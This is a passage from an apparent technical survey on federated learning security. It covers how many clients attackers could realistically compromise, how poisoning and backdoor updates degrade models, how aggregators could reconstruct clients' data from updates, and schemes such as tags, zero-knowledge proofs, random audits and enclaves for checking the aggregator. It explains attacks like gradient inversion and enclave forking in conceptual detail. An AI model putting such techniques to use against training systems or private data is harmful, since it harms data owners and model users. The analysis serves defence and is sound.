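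In his method, the server draws 16 examples using a secret key and asks each client how the model's error on those examples depends on the model's parameters. The client returns a fingerprint of the answer, divided into blocks. Honest clients can give slightly different answers because their computers round numbers differently. In his tests, up to 3.2 percent of the blocks differed between honest clients, compared with 89 percent when a client had altered the model. The server flags a client if more than 5 percent differ. The check caught both kinds of tampering in the tests without any false alarms, but a client can evade it by answering with an untouched copy of the model.

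A dishonest server could use the same test to frame a client by sending it a slightly different model from everyone else's, so that an honest answer fails to match the official fingerprint. The server could also use hardware differences as a pretext. Calculations on graphics processors differed from those on ordinary processors in up to 87 percent of blocks, so the protocol requires an ordinary processor and treats a mismatch blamed on a graphics processor as tampering. A client accused in this way would need a record of exactly which model and examples it had received.

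"Verifiable" has the same ambiguity. Cai et al. compare ten schemes and mark four, including their own, as verifiable, meaning that the scheme can check whether clients followed the protocol. Behnia et al. and Hsu et al. use the word for checks on the aggregator's result. A scheme that is verifiable in one paper's sense can therefore offer no protection against the cheating another paper addresses.

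None of the models in the table includes an independent audit, meaning a check of the aggregator's work by a party that the aggregator does not control. Kuehne-Schlinkert comes closest when he justifies trusting the server by saying that it operates under a "contractual and audit framework". He does not specify who would carry out that audit or what they would inspect, and the audit he designs and tests is the one that the server performs on its clients.

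## What is known about dishonest clients and aggregators in practice

Kuehne-Schlinkert considers an honest server commercially realistic, while many game-based defences are designed for large numbers of dishonest clients. The games cannot test either assumption because they assume values for how many clients an attacker controls, how much damage those clients do, and what an aggregator would gain by cheating. Researchers have estimated the first two for large networks of phones. They have also measured how much private data an aggregator could recover from updates, but not how often aggregators try to.

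### How many clients an attacker can control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed estimate of the share of clients an attacker could compromise. Two of its four authors worked at Google. The paper distinguishes "cross-device" systems, in which thousands to billions of phones or similar devices train a model, from "cross-silo" systems, in which up to a hundred organisations do. In cross-device systems, it estimates that an attacker who can only feed false data to clients could reach at most 0.1 percent of them, and that one who breaks into devices and can send any update could control at most 0.01 percent. Earlier studies of the same kinds of attack assumed 20 to 50 percent.

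The table applies these shares to a phone keyboard with a billion installations, roughly the number Shejwalkar and colleagues give for Google's Gboard, and compares them with the simulations described earlier.

| Estimate or simulation | Share of clients compromised | Equivalent number of phones |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic limit, attacker controls devices | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| Realistic limit, attacker feeds in false data | 0.1% | 1 million |
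| FedBBA | up to 30% | up to 300 million |
| Payment mechanism of Commey and colleagues | 50% | 500 million |
| FedGame | 60% and 80% | 600 and 800 million |
| StratFL | 10% to 90% | 100 to 900 million |

The realistic limits come from published surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised devices. The argument for them is mainly economic. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent access to devices that someone else has already hacked, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such an attacker could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

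At $25 per phone, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million and 600 million cost $15 billion. A large competitor or a government could afford the first sum, so cost is a better reason to rule out the attacker shares used in the simulations than to rule out attacks altogether. The argument also depends on the operator being able to stop one party from registering millions of fake clients, which would be much cheaper than buying phones.

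Shejwalkar and colleagues describe one plausible way to control more than 10 percent of clients, which is to be an insider at the company that makes the app. But such an insider could probably control the aggregator too. So in a phone network, the conditions that FedGame and StratFL were designed for are most likely to arise when the aggregator, which runs the defence, can no longer be trusted.

Percentages are less informative in cross-silo systems, where one dishonest hospital among ten is already 10 percent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to take over such clients, because organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. This argument is not an experimental result, and it applies better to outside hackers than to the competitors Dorner and colleagues describe, who control their own software and profit from their rivals' errors.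 A contract deters these competitors only if someone can prove they cheated.

### How much damage a few clients do

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, and the server selected 25 to 50 of them per round. They tested attacks that reduce overall accuracy, but not backdoors. The table shows the accuracy they report when the server takes a plain average.

| Training data | No attack | False data at 0.1% of clients | Control of 0.01% of clients |
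|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the last column does not support this well. Accuracy falls by about ten points on handwriting and nine on purchase records, and they describe a loss of three to seven points as significant for a commercial service. Their handwriting figures are also inconsistent, since elsewhere in the paper they put the loss at about two points when the attacker controls devices and five when it feeds in false data.

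Their accuracy measure also favours plain averaging, because they record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. They explain that an attacker who controls even one selected client can ruin a plain average and prevent further learning. The figures in the last column therefore probably show how much the model had learned before the server first picked a compromised client.

That moment comes much sooner in a large system. If 0.01 percent of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is

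$$1 - 0.9999^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

or about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, which raises the chance to 39 percent. Plain averaging survived in these simulations partly because the samples were small.

The evidence for simple defences is much stronger. Norm-bounding, for example, shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit to that limit before averaging. In the example from the first section, nine clients report 1.0 and one reports −19. With a limit of 1, the attacker's update counts as −1, and the average is 0.8 instead of −1.0. At the estimated compromise rates, attacks reduced accuracy by at most one point under norm-bounding, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several updates). Even with 1 percent of clients compromised, the loss was below one point in most settings.

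Slow poisoning worked somewhat better against norm-bounding. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with the attacker controlling 0.1 percent of clients. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points under norm-bounding and not at all under the other two rules. They report that in cross-silo systems, false data had no effect even under plain averaging.

If these results hold in deployed systems, an operator that wants to protect overall accuracy gains little from a defence that solves a game in every round. The results do not show whether such a defence is worth using against backdoors, which FedGame and FedBBA are designed to counter.

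### Newer work on compromised clients

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, broadly support this view and extend it to backdoors. They repeated well-known attacks on image, text and tabular data with clients that differed in their data, computing power and connections. The results varied more between datasets and from round to round than in idealised tests. Several attacks that had seemed reliable stopped working or noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which would make them easier to detect.

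Chen and colleagues also criticise simulations in which the same number of attackers takes part in every round. They calculate that if the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99 percent certain of having at least four in a round. The exact figure is 69, since the server does not pick the same client twice in a round. FedGame's main tests avoid this problem by including all ten clients in every round, which is realistic when the clients are organisations but not when they are phones.

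However, the 99 percent requirement makes attacks look harder than they are. An attacker with 40 of the 100 clients has at least four in 63 percent of rounds, which may be enough. The 1 in 100,000 chance that Chen and colleagues calculate also makes attacks look harder, because it is the chance that a given client is picked in five consecutive rounds. An attacker does not need the same client each time. With ten clients, an attacker has at least one in each of five consecutive rounds 13 percent of the time.

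Attack researchers still assume far higher compromise rates than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. *XFED* (2026) reports tests with 1 to 30 percent of clients malicious, including a simulation of 10,000 clients with 1 percent selected per round. The attack grew stronger as the malicious share increased. Even the lowest share is 100 times the estimated limit for attackers who control devices. Tests at high rates help show when a defence breaks, but not how likely such an attack is.

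Chen and colleagues also reviewed the defences available in widely used federated learning software. Of nine industry platforms, seven list no security guarantee against poisoning, and the other two offer Krum or similar rules. None of the nine lists a game-theoretic defence. The review covers the software's features, not any protections that operators may have added.

### What an aggregator can recover from updates

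In the privacy game of Zhang and colleagues, the aggregator's gain depends on how much of the clients' data it can reconstruct. Reconstruction experiments cover semi-honest aggregators and malicious ones that alter the model they send to clients. Most use images, because anyone can see whether a reconstruction succeeded.

The strongest recent results are in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026). Earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100 examples, even when the attacker completely controlled the model. Without altering the model, the paper's attack recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With an altered model, it recovered more than 90 percent of the images in batches of several hundred. It recovered the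 images exactly, along with their labels.

With this attack, the aggregator can also confirm which reconstructions are correct without access to the original data. This undermines the privacy game's assumption that the aggregator cannot judge its own success and has to rely on an oracle's estimates. The attack calculates the data directly instead of improving a guess step by step, so the game's formula for the cost of effort does not apply.

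However, the results hold only if each client takes a single training step on one batch and sends the exact result. In federated averaging, clients usually take several steps and send an update that combines them.

### How training conditions limit reconstruction

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, tested image reconstruction under more realistic conditions. They assumed a semi-honest aggregator and measured how much each reconstruction differed from the original image, with zero meaning identical. They treated an image as unrecognisable above 0.1. The table shows how the difference grew as clients took more steps before sending an update.

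| Steps before sending | Four small photographs, 10 classes | Eight small photographs, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

An aggregator that had trained an image generator on similar data did better after two steps on the first dataset, but also failed after four. Even with a single step, reconstruction worked well only for images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Reconstruction also became harder as training progressed, and for one of the nine models tested, it failed after about 15 of 100 rounds.

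Some reconstructions looked plausible but lacked important information. For example, a clock was recognisable but did not show the right time, and text and numbers disappeared. Du and colleagues also found that clients could protect themselves by rounding their updates coarsely, which in one test reduced accuracy by no more than five points. Their general conclusion that simple protections preserve accuracy is less well supported, because they count any accuracy loss of up to 30 percent as acceptable.

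Du and colleagues wrote that a semi-honest aggregator using direct calculation could recover only a single image, and only from a shallow model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's results overturn that claim, so the limit on batch size applied to the attacks of the time, not to semi-honest aggregators in general. The newer attack does not address the protection that multiple training steps provide, so that finding still stands.

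How much protection this gives depends on the client. Du and colleagues expect clients to hold thousands of examples and take many steps, but Shejwalkar and colleagues put the typical range for a phone at 50 to 1,000 examples. In one pass over 50 examples, a phone takes five steps if it uses batches of ten, and one step if it uses a single batch.

Du and colleagues mostly dismiss malicious aggregators because, they argue, clients could easily notice the unusual models these aggregators send out. *Hear No Evil* (2025) supports this argument with a detection method that uses statistical checks to flag suspicious parameters before a client starts training. The paper concludes that such attacks are not a serious threat if clients use appropriate detection. However, an operator that writes the clients' software can also decide whether it performs the checks.

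In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion to Du and colleagues for semi-honest aggregators. They found that reconstruction "appears improbable" for modern image models, even when the update comes from a single image. They also tested three models that locate objects in images, and only one was vulnerable, under an unusual training setting. Most of the authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

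Valadi and colleagues tested attacks that improve a guess step by step, but excluded attackers who have a generator trained on similar data. They also left out attacks that calculate the data directly, partly because these typically require an altered model. That reason no longer holds after the 2026 result. Their conclusion therefore covers one family of attacks on image models, not everything a semi-honest aggregator could do.

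Images are also a poor guide to text prediction, the best-known use of federated learning. Du and colleagues say that attacks currently pose a limited threat to language models, but that researchers lack good measures of leakage from text. An aggregator may not need to reconstruct whole sentences. In Bonawitz and colleagues' keyboard example, the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words someone has typed.

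None of these experiments estimates what the recovered data is worth, and without that value the privacy game cannot predict whether an aggregator will spy. They also do not cover falsified scores, withheld payments or skewed weights. An aggregator can do any of these things at will, so the open questions are what it would gain and whether anyone would notice.

### Who runs the aggregator

In large deployments, the company that provides the service usually runs the aggregator. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google has used federated learning to predict the next word and suggest emoji in Gboard, to recognise spoken commands for virtual assistants, and to select text on Android phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues add speech recognition for Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

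Such a company has little reason to spoil its own model, but it could have a reason to spy. A keyboard company could learn what people type more easily by changing the app to send it that text than by reconstructing the text from updates, so reconstruction adds less. It still has some advantage, because people can examine the app and the messages it sends but cannot see what the company does with updates once they arrive. In a group of hospitals or banks, the operator may have no control over the clients' software, and the updates may be its only source of their data.

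Daly and colleagues, who all work at Google, acknowledge that a dishonest or compromised provider could infer private details from individual updates. They write that current systems offer "little in the way of verifiability of server-side computations". Their account of what outsiders can inspect distinguishes three parts of the system:

- **Software on the phone:** Users could examine the installed program and its network traffic from the start. Since about 2021, they have also been able to read the source code of some systems, while others remain closed.
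- **Match between code and phone:** Checking that a phone really runs the published code is possible but difficult, and this did not change between 2017 and 2024.
- **Calculations on the server:** Clients cannot verify these, and Daly and colleagues present such checks as a goal for 2025 and later, based on trusted hardware.

Google uses secure aggregation for some Gboard and Android models. Daly and colleagues warn that a malicious provider could still insert messages to expose one person's information, and they consider scalable protection against this an open problem. In the software review by Chen and colleagues, four of the nine industry platforms list secure aggregation. Three of the other five list homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers and can also hide individual updates.

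Google's strongest formal privacy guarantees also depend on the server's honesty. More than thirty Gboard language models have differential privacy guarantees with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. Apart from a tiny additional probability, including one device's data can change the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most 2.7 at the lower end of this range and about 880,000 at the upper end. The upper figure is a weak guarantee, although it is a worst-case limit and the model may leak less.

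These guarantees depend on noise that the server adds, so they hold only if the server actually adds it. Google has also trained models with noise added on the phones, which removes this dependence, but the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee. Daly and colleagues therefore describe the server as a trusted aggregator in the version where it adds the noise, which gives better accuracy and stronger guarantees.

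### What regulators ask for

In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency published *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*. They advise organisations not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. They also say that the organisation responsible for the data should assess each system from the design stage and add safeguards if someone could extract personal data from the updates.

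The two regulators consider reconstruction complicated, possible for only a fraction of the training data, and in most cases perhaps impossible. This view matches the experiments with several training steps better than the newer single-step results. They suggest measures for the server and its connections to clients, including secure aggregation, trusted hardware and differential privacy. Their document is a factual description of the technology and not an official policy position of the European supervisor.

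Its discussion of integrity covers false training data and tampering with clients' updates, on the device or in transit. It treats the server as a target to protect from attackers and does not address a server that deliberately miscalculates the average. An organisation could follow this advice and still give its clients no way to check the model they receive.

Uncertainty about leakage has affected a real project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information that the other participant could reconstruct. The project was not extended, although the authority had not found any data theft. According to Valadi and colleagues, Swedish regulators have since become more favourable towards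 federated learning, as long as organisations assess the risks.

Their experiments do not show whether the authority was right, because they tested images and the pilot used tables of patient data. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did recover data from tables, but again from a single training step.

### No documented case of a cheating aggregator

There seems to be no public record of an aggregator caught falsifying a model, withholding payments or reconstructing clients' data in a deployed system. Behnia and colleagues support their doubts about servers' honesty with research on possible attacks, not an incident.

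The absence of a known case is weak evidence of honesty when outsiders cannot inspect the server. Suppose one operator in ten cheats and outsiders would catch 5 percent of those that cheat. If nobody has caught a particular operator, the probability that it cheats falls only from 10 to 9.5 percent. If outsiders would catch 90 percent, the probability would fall to 1.1 percent.

The chance of discovery also depends on the kind of cheating. An aggregator that sends clients an altered model leaves evidence on their devices. Reading individual updates, skewing the weights or omitting the promised noise may leave no evidence outside the server, so a lack of reports is even weaker evidence that these don't happen.

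## Ways to check the aggregator's work

An aggregator can skew weights or drop updates without leaving evidence only if nobody requires it to produce any. Under verifiable aggregation, it has to send evidence along with its result, so that clients or outsiders can detect cheating. Depending on the method, a check could establish that:

- the announced total is the sum of the updates that the aggregator says it used;
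- the aggregator left out no update;
- it applied the stated aggregation rule, such as a median or a filter;
- it sent every client the same model;
- it calculated scores and payments correctly.

An aggregator can pass one of these checks and fail another. In the example with ten clients, nine report 1.0 and one reports −19, so the median is 1.0 and the mean is −1.0. If the aggregator promised to take the median but announces the mean, it passes a check that the sum is correct but fails a check that it followed the promised rule.

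### Tags that add up as the updates do

The sum of the clients' updates is the easiest property to check. In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025), each client attaches tags, called homomorphic authenticators, to its update. Adding up the clients' tags produces a valid tag for the sum.

Suppose two clients have updates 3 and 5. They share a secret multiplier, 7, and each has a secret offset for this round, 20 for the first client and 31 for the second. A client's tag is 7 times its update plus its offset.

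| | Update | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 3 | 7 × 3 + 20 = 41 |
| Client 2 | 5 | 7 × 5 + 31 = 66 |
| Total | 8 | 107 |

The aggregator returns the total, 8, and the combined tag, 107. The clients know the multiplier and the offsets, so they calculate 7 × 8 + 20 + 31 = 107 and accept the total. To announce 9 instead, the aggregator would need the tag 114, which it cannot work out without the multiplier. The offsets change every round so that the aggregator cannot reuse an old total with its old tag.

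In this toy version, a dishonest client could reveal the multiplier to the aggregator. The real scheme avoids this by giving each client its own secret key, and anyone can check the combined tag with the clients' public keys. Clients also mask their updates with secure aggregation, so the aggregator learns only the total.

Bottoni and colleagues measured the extra time and data that the tags require for a model with one million parameters, not counting secure aggregation. A client took 2.8 seconds to create its tags and 10 milliseconds to check the result. The aggregator took 15 milliseconds to combine the tags of 1,000 clients. Each client sent only 2.8 extra kilobytes, because one tag covers 100,000 parameters. These tests ran on a virtual machine with 32 processor cores, so a phone would probably take longer.

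The tags work only with whole numbers, so clients have to round their updates. Keeping four decimal places did not reduce accuracy, but keeping only two lowered accuracy on photographs from 79 to 10 percent, which is no better than guessing.

The tags do not solve the problem of missing updates. In the toy example, the aggregator could drop the second client and announce a total of 3 with the tag 41. Clients that expect both offsets would calculate 72 and reject the total. But if the aggregator claims that the second client lost its connection, the others will leave out its offset, calculate 7 × 3 + 20 = 41 and accept the total.

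As described, the real scheme needs every client to finish the round, because the masks cancel only if all of them arrive. Bottoni and colleagues write that they could extend it to tolerate lost connections. The remaining clients could not then tell a lost connection from an update the aggregator discarded. The excluded client could tell the difference, but it would need proof that it had sent its update in time.

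### Proofs on a public bulletin board

A public record of what each client sent can provide that proof. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses a bulletin board, a public log that nobody can edit or delete from, such as a blockchain.

Clients do not post their updates openly. They post sealed values, which hide a number but prevent the client from changing it later. Cryptographers call these "commitments", in a different sense from a player's commitment to a strategy. To seal the number $m$, a client picks a random number $o$ and posts $mG + oH$, where $G$ and $H$ are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add sealed values without opening them:

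$$(3G + o_1H) + (5G + o_2H) = 8G + (o_1+o_2)H$$

A round has four steps:

1. Each client scales its update to a length of 1. It seals every parameter and the original length, signs the sealed values and posts them. It also sends the aggregator the update itself and the random numbers that open the seals.
2. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates to find the average direction. It then calculates each update's cosine similarity to that direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
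3. It averages the updates whose similarity reaches a public threshold, using their original lengths.
4. It posts zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about sealed values is true without revealing the values. The proofs cover the similarities, the comparisons with the threshold and the final average.

Anyone with access to the board can audit the aggregator independently by checking the proofs. The auditor takes the list of updates from the board rather than from the aggregator, so the proof fails if the aggregator leaves out an update. Clients can also compare the model they receive with the sealed average on the board, which exposes an aggregator that sends out different models.

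The proofs do not reveal which updates the aggregator rejected, or how many. This stops attackers from learning how much they can manipulate an update before the filter rejects it, but honest clients also cannot find out whether the filter rejected theirs.

The aggregator sees every update in full, so the method does not prevent it from spying on them. Lesaignoux and colleagues leave that problem aside because also hiding the updates from the aggregator would make filtering and proving much harder. They chose their filter partly because it takes little computation to prove. A median requires sorting and Krum requires comparing every pair of updates, which would make the proofs much larger.

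This choice reduced accuracy only slightly in tests with six attacks, three datasets and between 10 and 40 percent of clients malicious. Accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than without an attack, compared with 1.8 points lower for an earlier version of the defence that is impractical to prove, 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. All six attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy, so the tests did not measure how well the filter stops backdoors.

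In the prototype, the proofs took minutes to generate and check, and they needed hundreds of megabytes of storage. For one million parameters and 1,000 clients, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that each round would require 30 minutes to generate the proofs and 14 minutes to check them. A client that colludes with the aggregator could still submit an update scaled to the wrong length. Preventing this requires another proof from each client, which would add an estimated 28 minutes of checking. These delays might be acceptable for hospitals that spend months collecting scans, but probably not for a phone network that trains for thousands of rounds.

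The bulletin board also creates a new way to disrupt training. A client could post sealed values but never send the numbers that open them. Without them, the aggregator could not complete its proof, and an auditor could not tell whether the client had withheld the numbers or the aggregator was falsely claiming not to have received them.

### Check values inside encrypted updates

*SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks the total while keeping the updates hidden. Before encrypting its update, each client appends check values, which are weighted sums of its parameters with secret weights. The servers then add up the check values along with the updates.

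For example, suppose the updates are (3, 1) and (5, 2) and the secret weights are 2 and 5. The check values are 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11 and 2 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 20, which add up to 31. The honest total is (8, 3), and its weighted sum is also 31. If the server changes the total to (9, 3), the weighted sum becomes 33 and the check fails. A server that knew the weights could change the total to (13, 1) without being caught, so the weights must stay hidden from it.

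Each client includes two such check values and a "heartbeat" value that ties the update to its context. Three servers with different roles do all the checking, so clients can disconnect as soon as they have sent their updates. Clients must therefore rely on the servers to report a failed check. Gao and colleagues report that the audit accounts for only a small part of the total resource use.

A weighted sum alone cannot show that a client is missing. If the server drops the second update together with its check value, the remaining total is (3, 1) and the remaining check value is 11, which still match. Detecting the omission requires a record of which clients took part.

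### Random audits

The aggregator may not need to prove its work in every round if it cannot predict whose update will be checked. In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026), one secretly chosen client audits each round by planting a harmless backdoor in its own update. The trigger is a two-by-two-pixel pattern, and the client multiplies the backdoor's part of the update by ten so that it survives averaging.

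When the new model arrives, the auditor tests it on images with this trigger. If the model assigns them the auditor's chosen label at least 70 percent of the time, the auditor concludes that the aggregator included the auditor's update. In tests on three image datasets, the rate stayed above 70 percent when the aggregator included the update and fell to about 10 percent when it did not. Later training mostly erases each backdoor. At the end, clients train on clean data to remove what is left, without sending the result to the server.

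Suppose the aggregator leaves out a share $r$ of the clients in each of $k$ rounds. In any one round, the auditor is among the omitted clients with probability $r$. The probability of detecting at least one omission is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-r)^k$$

With $r = 0.1$, this is 10 percent after one round, 65 percent after ten and more than 99.99 percent after 100.

The formula assumes that each round's auditor is chosen at random, independently of earlier rounds and of what the aggregator does. The published schedule does not meet this condition. It gives each of the $n$ clients a secret number from 0 to $n-1$, and a client audits whenever the round number, divided by $n$, leaves that remainder, so the same random order repeats every $n$ rounds.

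With ten clients, an aggregator that omits the same client every round is certain to be caught within ten rounds, which is better than the formula predicts. But the aggregator could omit client 3 only in rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on. The same client audits all of these rounds, so if client 3 does not catch the omission in round 1, it never will. After ten such omissions, the formula gives a detection probability of 65 percent, but the actual probability is still 10 percent.

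The auditor also announces whether it accepts the result. If the aggregator can see who makes each announcement, it knows the whole schedule after $n$ rounds. Drawing a new auditor at random in every round and keeping the announcements anonymous would restore independence.

Even with a better schedule, the audit detects only missing updates. An aggregator that includes every update and adds a small backdoor of its own would probably pass. If it can see individual updates, it could also pass every audit by sending each client a different model that contains that client's update but not the others'. Secure aggregation makes sending different models harder, because the aggregator cannot separate one client's update from the total.

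The method also works only because plain averaging lets a single client plant a backdoor. A defence such as FedGame is designed to suppress backdoor updates, so an honest aggregator that used one could appear to be cheating.

The audit's main advantage is speed. It took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds per round on a graphics processor and did not increase message size. LightVeriFL, a cryptographic scheme from 2024, took 39 seconds for the smallest model and 1,934 seconds for the largest, which has about 11 million parameters. The audit was almost 1,900 times as fast for the largest model, but newer cryptography narrows the gap. If the time needed to create Bottoni and colleagues' tags grows in proportion to the number of parameters, creating them for this model would take about half a minute. The tags also cover every client in each round, while the audit covers only one.

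### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor whose contents the server's operator cannot read. It can send clients a signed report identifying the program it is running, so they can compare that program with the published code. The program could apply any aggregation rule, including a median, without a mathematical proof of each step.

Google's design for confidential federated computations, published in 2024, combines such hardware with open-source code so that outsiders can check how the server processes clients' data. The systems that Daly and colleagues describe do not allow this check.

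An enclave loses its contents when it crashes. To avoid starting again, the operator can store an encrypted copy of the enclave's state outside it. But a dishonest operator can then restart two enclaves from the same copy, which is called a forking attack. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) explains how this can defeat differential privacy when the enclave uses related noise in different rounds and has to remember it.

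Suppose the enclave is about to add secret noise of 4 to a total. The operator makes two copies of the enclave's state. It runs the first copy with fake clients that send zeros and a target client whose update is 3, and gets 7. It runs the second with only the fake clients and gets 4. The difference, 3, is the target's update.

To prevent this, the enclave releases a round's result only after a group of clients acting as auditors has signed the state the round started from. An honest auditor signs each state only once. The enclave chooses the auditors at random, so the operator cannot fill the group with clients it controls.

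Suppose 90 of 129 auditors have to sign. Two versions of the same round would need 180 signatures, so at least 51 auditors would have to sign both. If 10 percent of all clients are corrupt, a group of 129 contains only about 13 corrupt clients on average.

Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that if 10 percent of clients are corrupt and 10 percent drop out, 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the probability of a successful fork to at most one in 100 million over 10,000 rounds with ten million clients. The same limit holds for the probability that missing auditors halt training. The average client audits 0.13 times during the whole run, so most never do. The group of auditors has to be much larger if many honest clients are offline, because corrupt clients that stay online then make up a larger share of the candidates.

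An auditor receives about 5 kilobytes and replies with 64 bytes. A client that contributes an update receives another 5 kilobytes and sends 144 extra bytes. These amounts don't depend on the model's size. The part of the enclave's program that manages rounds and auditors is easier for outsiders to inspect because it has only about 700 lines of code, not counting libraries.

This system protects clients' privacy but not the model. Within agreed limits on how often each client participates, the server chooses which clients take part and which model they train on. It could throw away the enclave's result and send out another model in the next round, though all clients in that round would receive the same one.

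The security proof also does not cover attacks that extract secrets from the hardware, for example by measuring how long calculations take. Clients have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and an outside service has to certify that the client list does not contain too many corrupt clients.

### Who is accountable to whom

An outside auditor may check the clients rather than the aggregator. In *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the aggregator forwards every update to a server run by another organisation, which holds root data that the aggregator lacks. This server scores clients much as the aggregator does under FLTrust, but compares only the most important parameters of each client's update with its own. It returns the scores and rescaled updates, and the aggregator uses the scores as weights.

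This arrangement makes only the clients accountable. The paper assumes that the aggregator is honest because it started the training, and that the outside server is honest because of legal rules and its reputation. Nobody checks whether the aggregator uses the scores it receives. Clients also have to reveal their updates to a second organisation.

Every update travels to the outside server and back. With 20 clients per round, as in the experiments, and a model of ten million parameters at 4 bytes each, this adds 800 megabytes in each direction. The outside server doesn't need to return the updates, since it could send one score and one scaling factor per client instead.

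A small change would make this an independent audit. The outside server already has the updates and the scores, so it could calculate the weighted average itself and tell clients whether the announced model matches. The server still would not detect updates the aggregator never forwarded.

*PoCoFL* makes both clients and the aggregator accountable to policies they agree on before training. A hospital might have to prove that its local model reaches a certain quality on its own data, or has not become much worse at earlier tasks. The aggregator has to prove that it used every recorded update exactly once and with the agreed weights. An auditor, such as a supervisory authority, can repeat these checks later without seeing the private data.

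Regulation is one reason to collect such evidence. *PoCoFL* links the evidence to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The amount of work the proofs take depends on the policy, since parties prove only what it requires and not every step of training.

However, the proof covers only the recorded updates, and a malicious aggregator can control what is recorded. If it discards a hospital's update before recording it, its proof will still be valid. *PoCoFL* treats this problem as out of scope and suggests adding a public append-only log, like the one Lesaignoux and colleagues use, as a safeguard. The paper's main threat model also excludes collusion between clients and the aggregator.

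### Comparing the methods

The table applies the five properties to each method except FL-OA, which establishes none of them because it does not check the aggregator.

| Method | Correct sum | No update left out | Robust rule applied | Same model for all | Correct scores and payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags (Bottoni and colleagues) | Yes | Only if every client must take part | No | Yes, if clients agree on who took part | No |
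| Public proofs (Lesaignoux and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for updates on the board | Yes | Yes | Similarity scores only |
| Hidden check values (SealAgg) | Yes, if the servers report failures | Not by weighted sums alone | No | Clients do not check this | No |
| Random audits (Qin and colleagues) | No | Probably, over many rounds | No | No | No |
| Enclave with client auditors (Takagi and Hasegawa) | Yes, including the noise | No | No | Within each round | No |
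| Agreed policies (PoCoFL) | Yes | Only among recorded updates | If the policy requires it | If clients see the same record | If the policy requires it |

The public proofs check the most properties, but they also require the most computation and let the aggregator see the updates. The tags require much less computation and work with secure aggregation, but they cannot check a robust aggregation rule.

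None of the methods checks payments, although checks for some payment rules would be easy to add. Chakarov and colleagues propose a charge that depends on the squared length of each update. In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, clients already post their sealed lengths and the aggregator already proves statements about squares, so it could prove in the same way that it had charged the right amounts. Payments based on a private test would be harder to check, because the aggregator would have to prove what a neural network predicts for each sealed test example.

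### Why a correct proof can accompany a poisoned model

All these proofs start from the updates that clients choose to send. In the example with ten clients, the attacker can create a valid tag for −19 just as honest clients do for 1.0. The combined tag then passes the check, which shows only that the aggregator added the updates correctly. The model still moves by −1.0 instead of 1.0.

Proving that the aggregator applied a robust rule helps only against attacks that the rule can stop. The filter of Lesaignoux and colleagues rejects −19 because it points in the wrong direction. If the attacker sends +19 instead, the filter accepts the update at its full length. The average is then (9 + 19)/10 = 2.8, almost three times the honest clients' average, and the aggregator can still prove that it followed the rule.

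The filter also made mistakes in the tests, and a proof would be valid even when the filter had misclassified a client. In the handwriting test, under the attack that was hardest to detect, the filter classified about 91 percent of clients correctly when 10 percent were malicious, but 81 percent when 40 percent were.

Proofs by clients have a similar limitation. Under *PoCoFL*, a hospital could invent patient records that its poisoned model classifies well, then truthfully prove that the model meets the quality limit on those records. Hospitals could register sealed datasets when they join, which would stop them from swapping records later but not from registering false ones.

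## Games in which the aggregator may cheat

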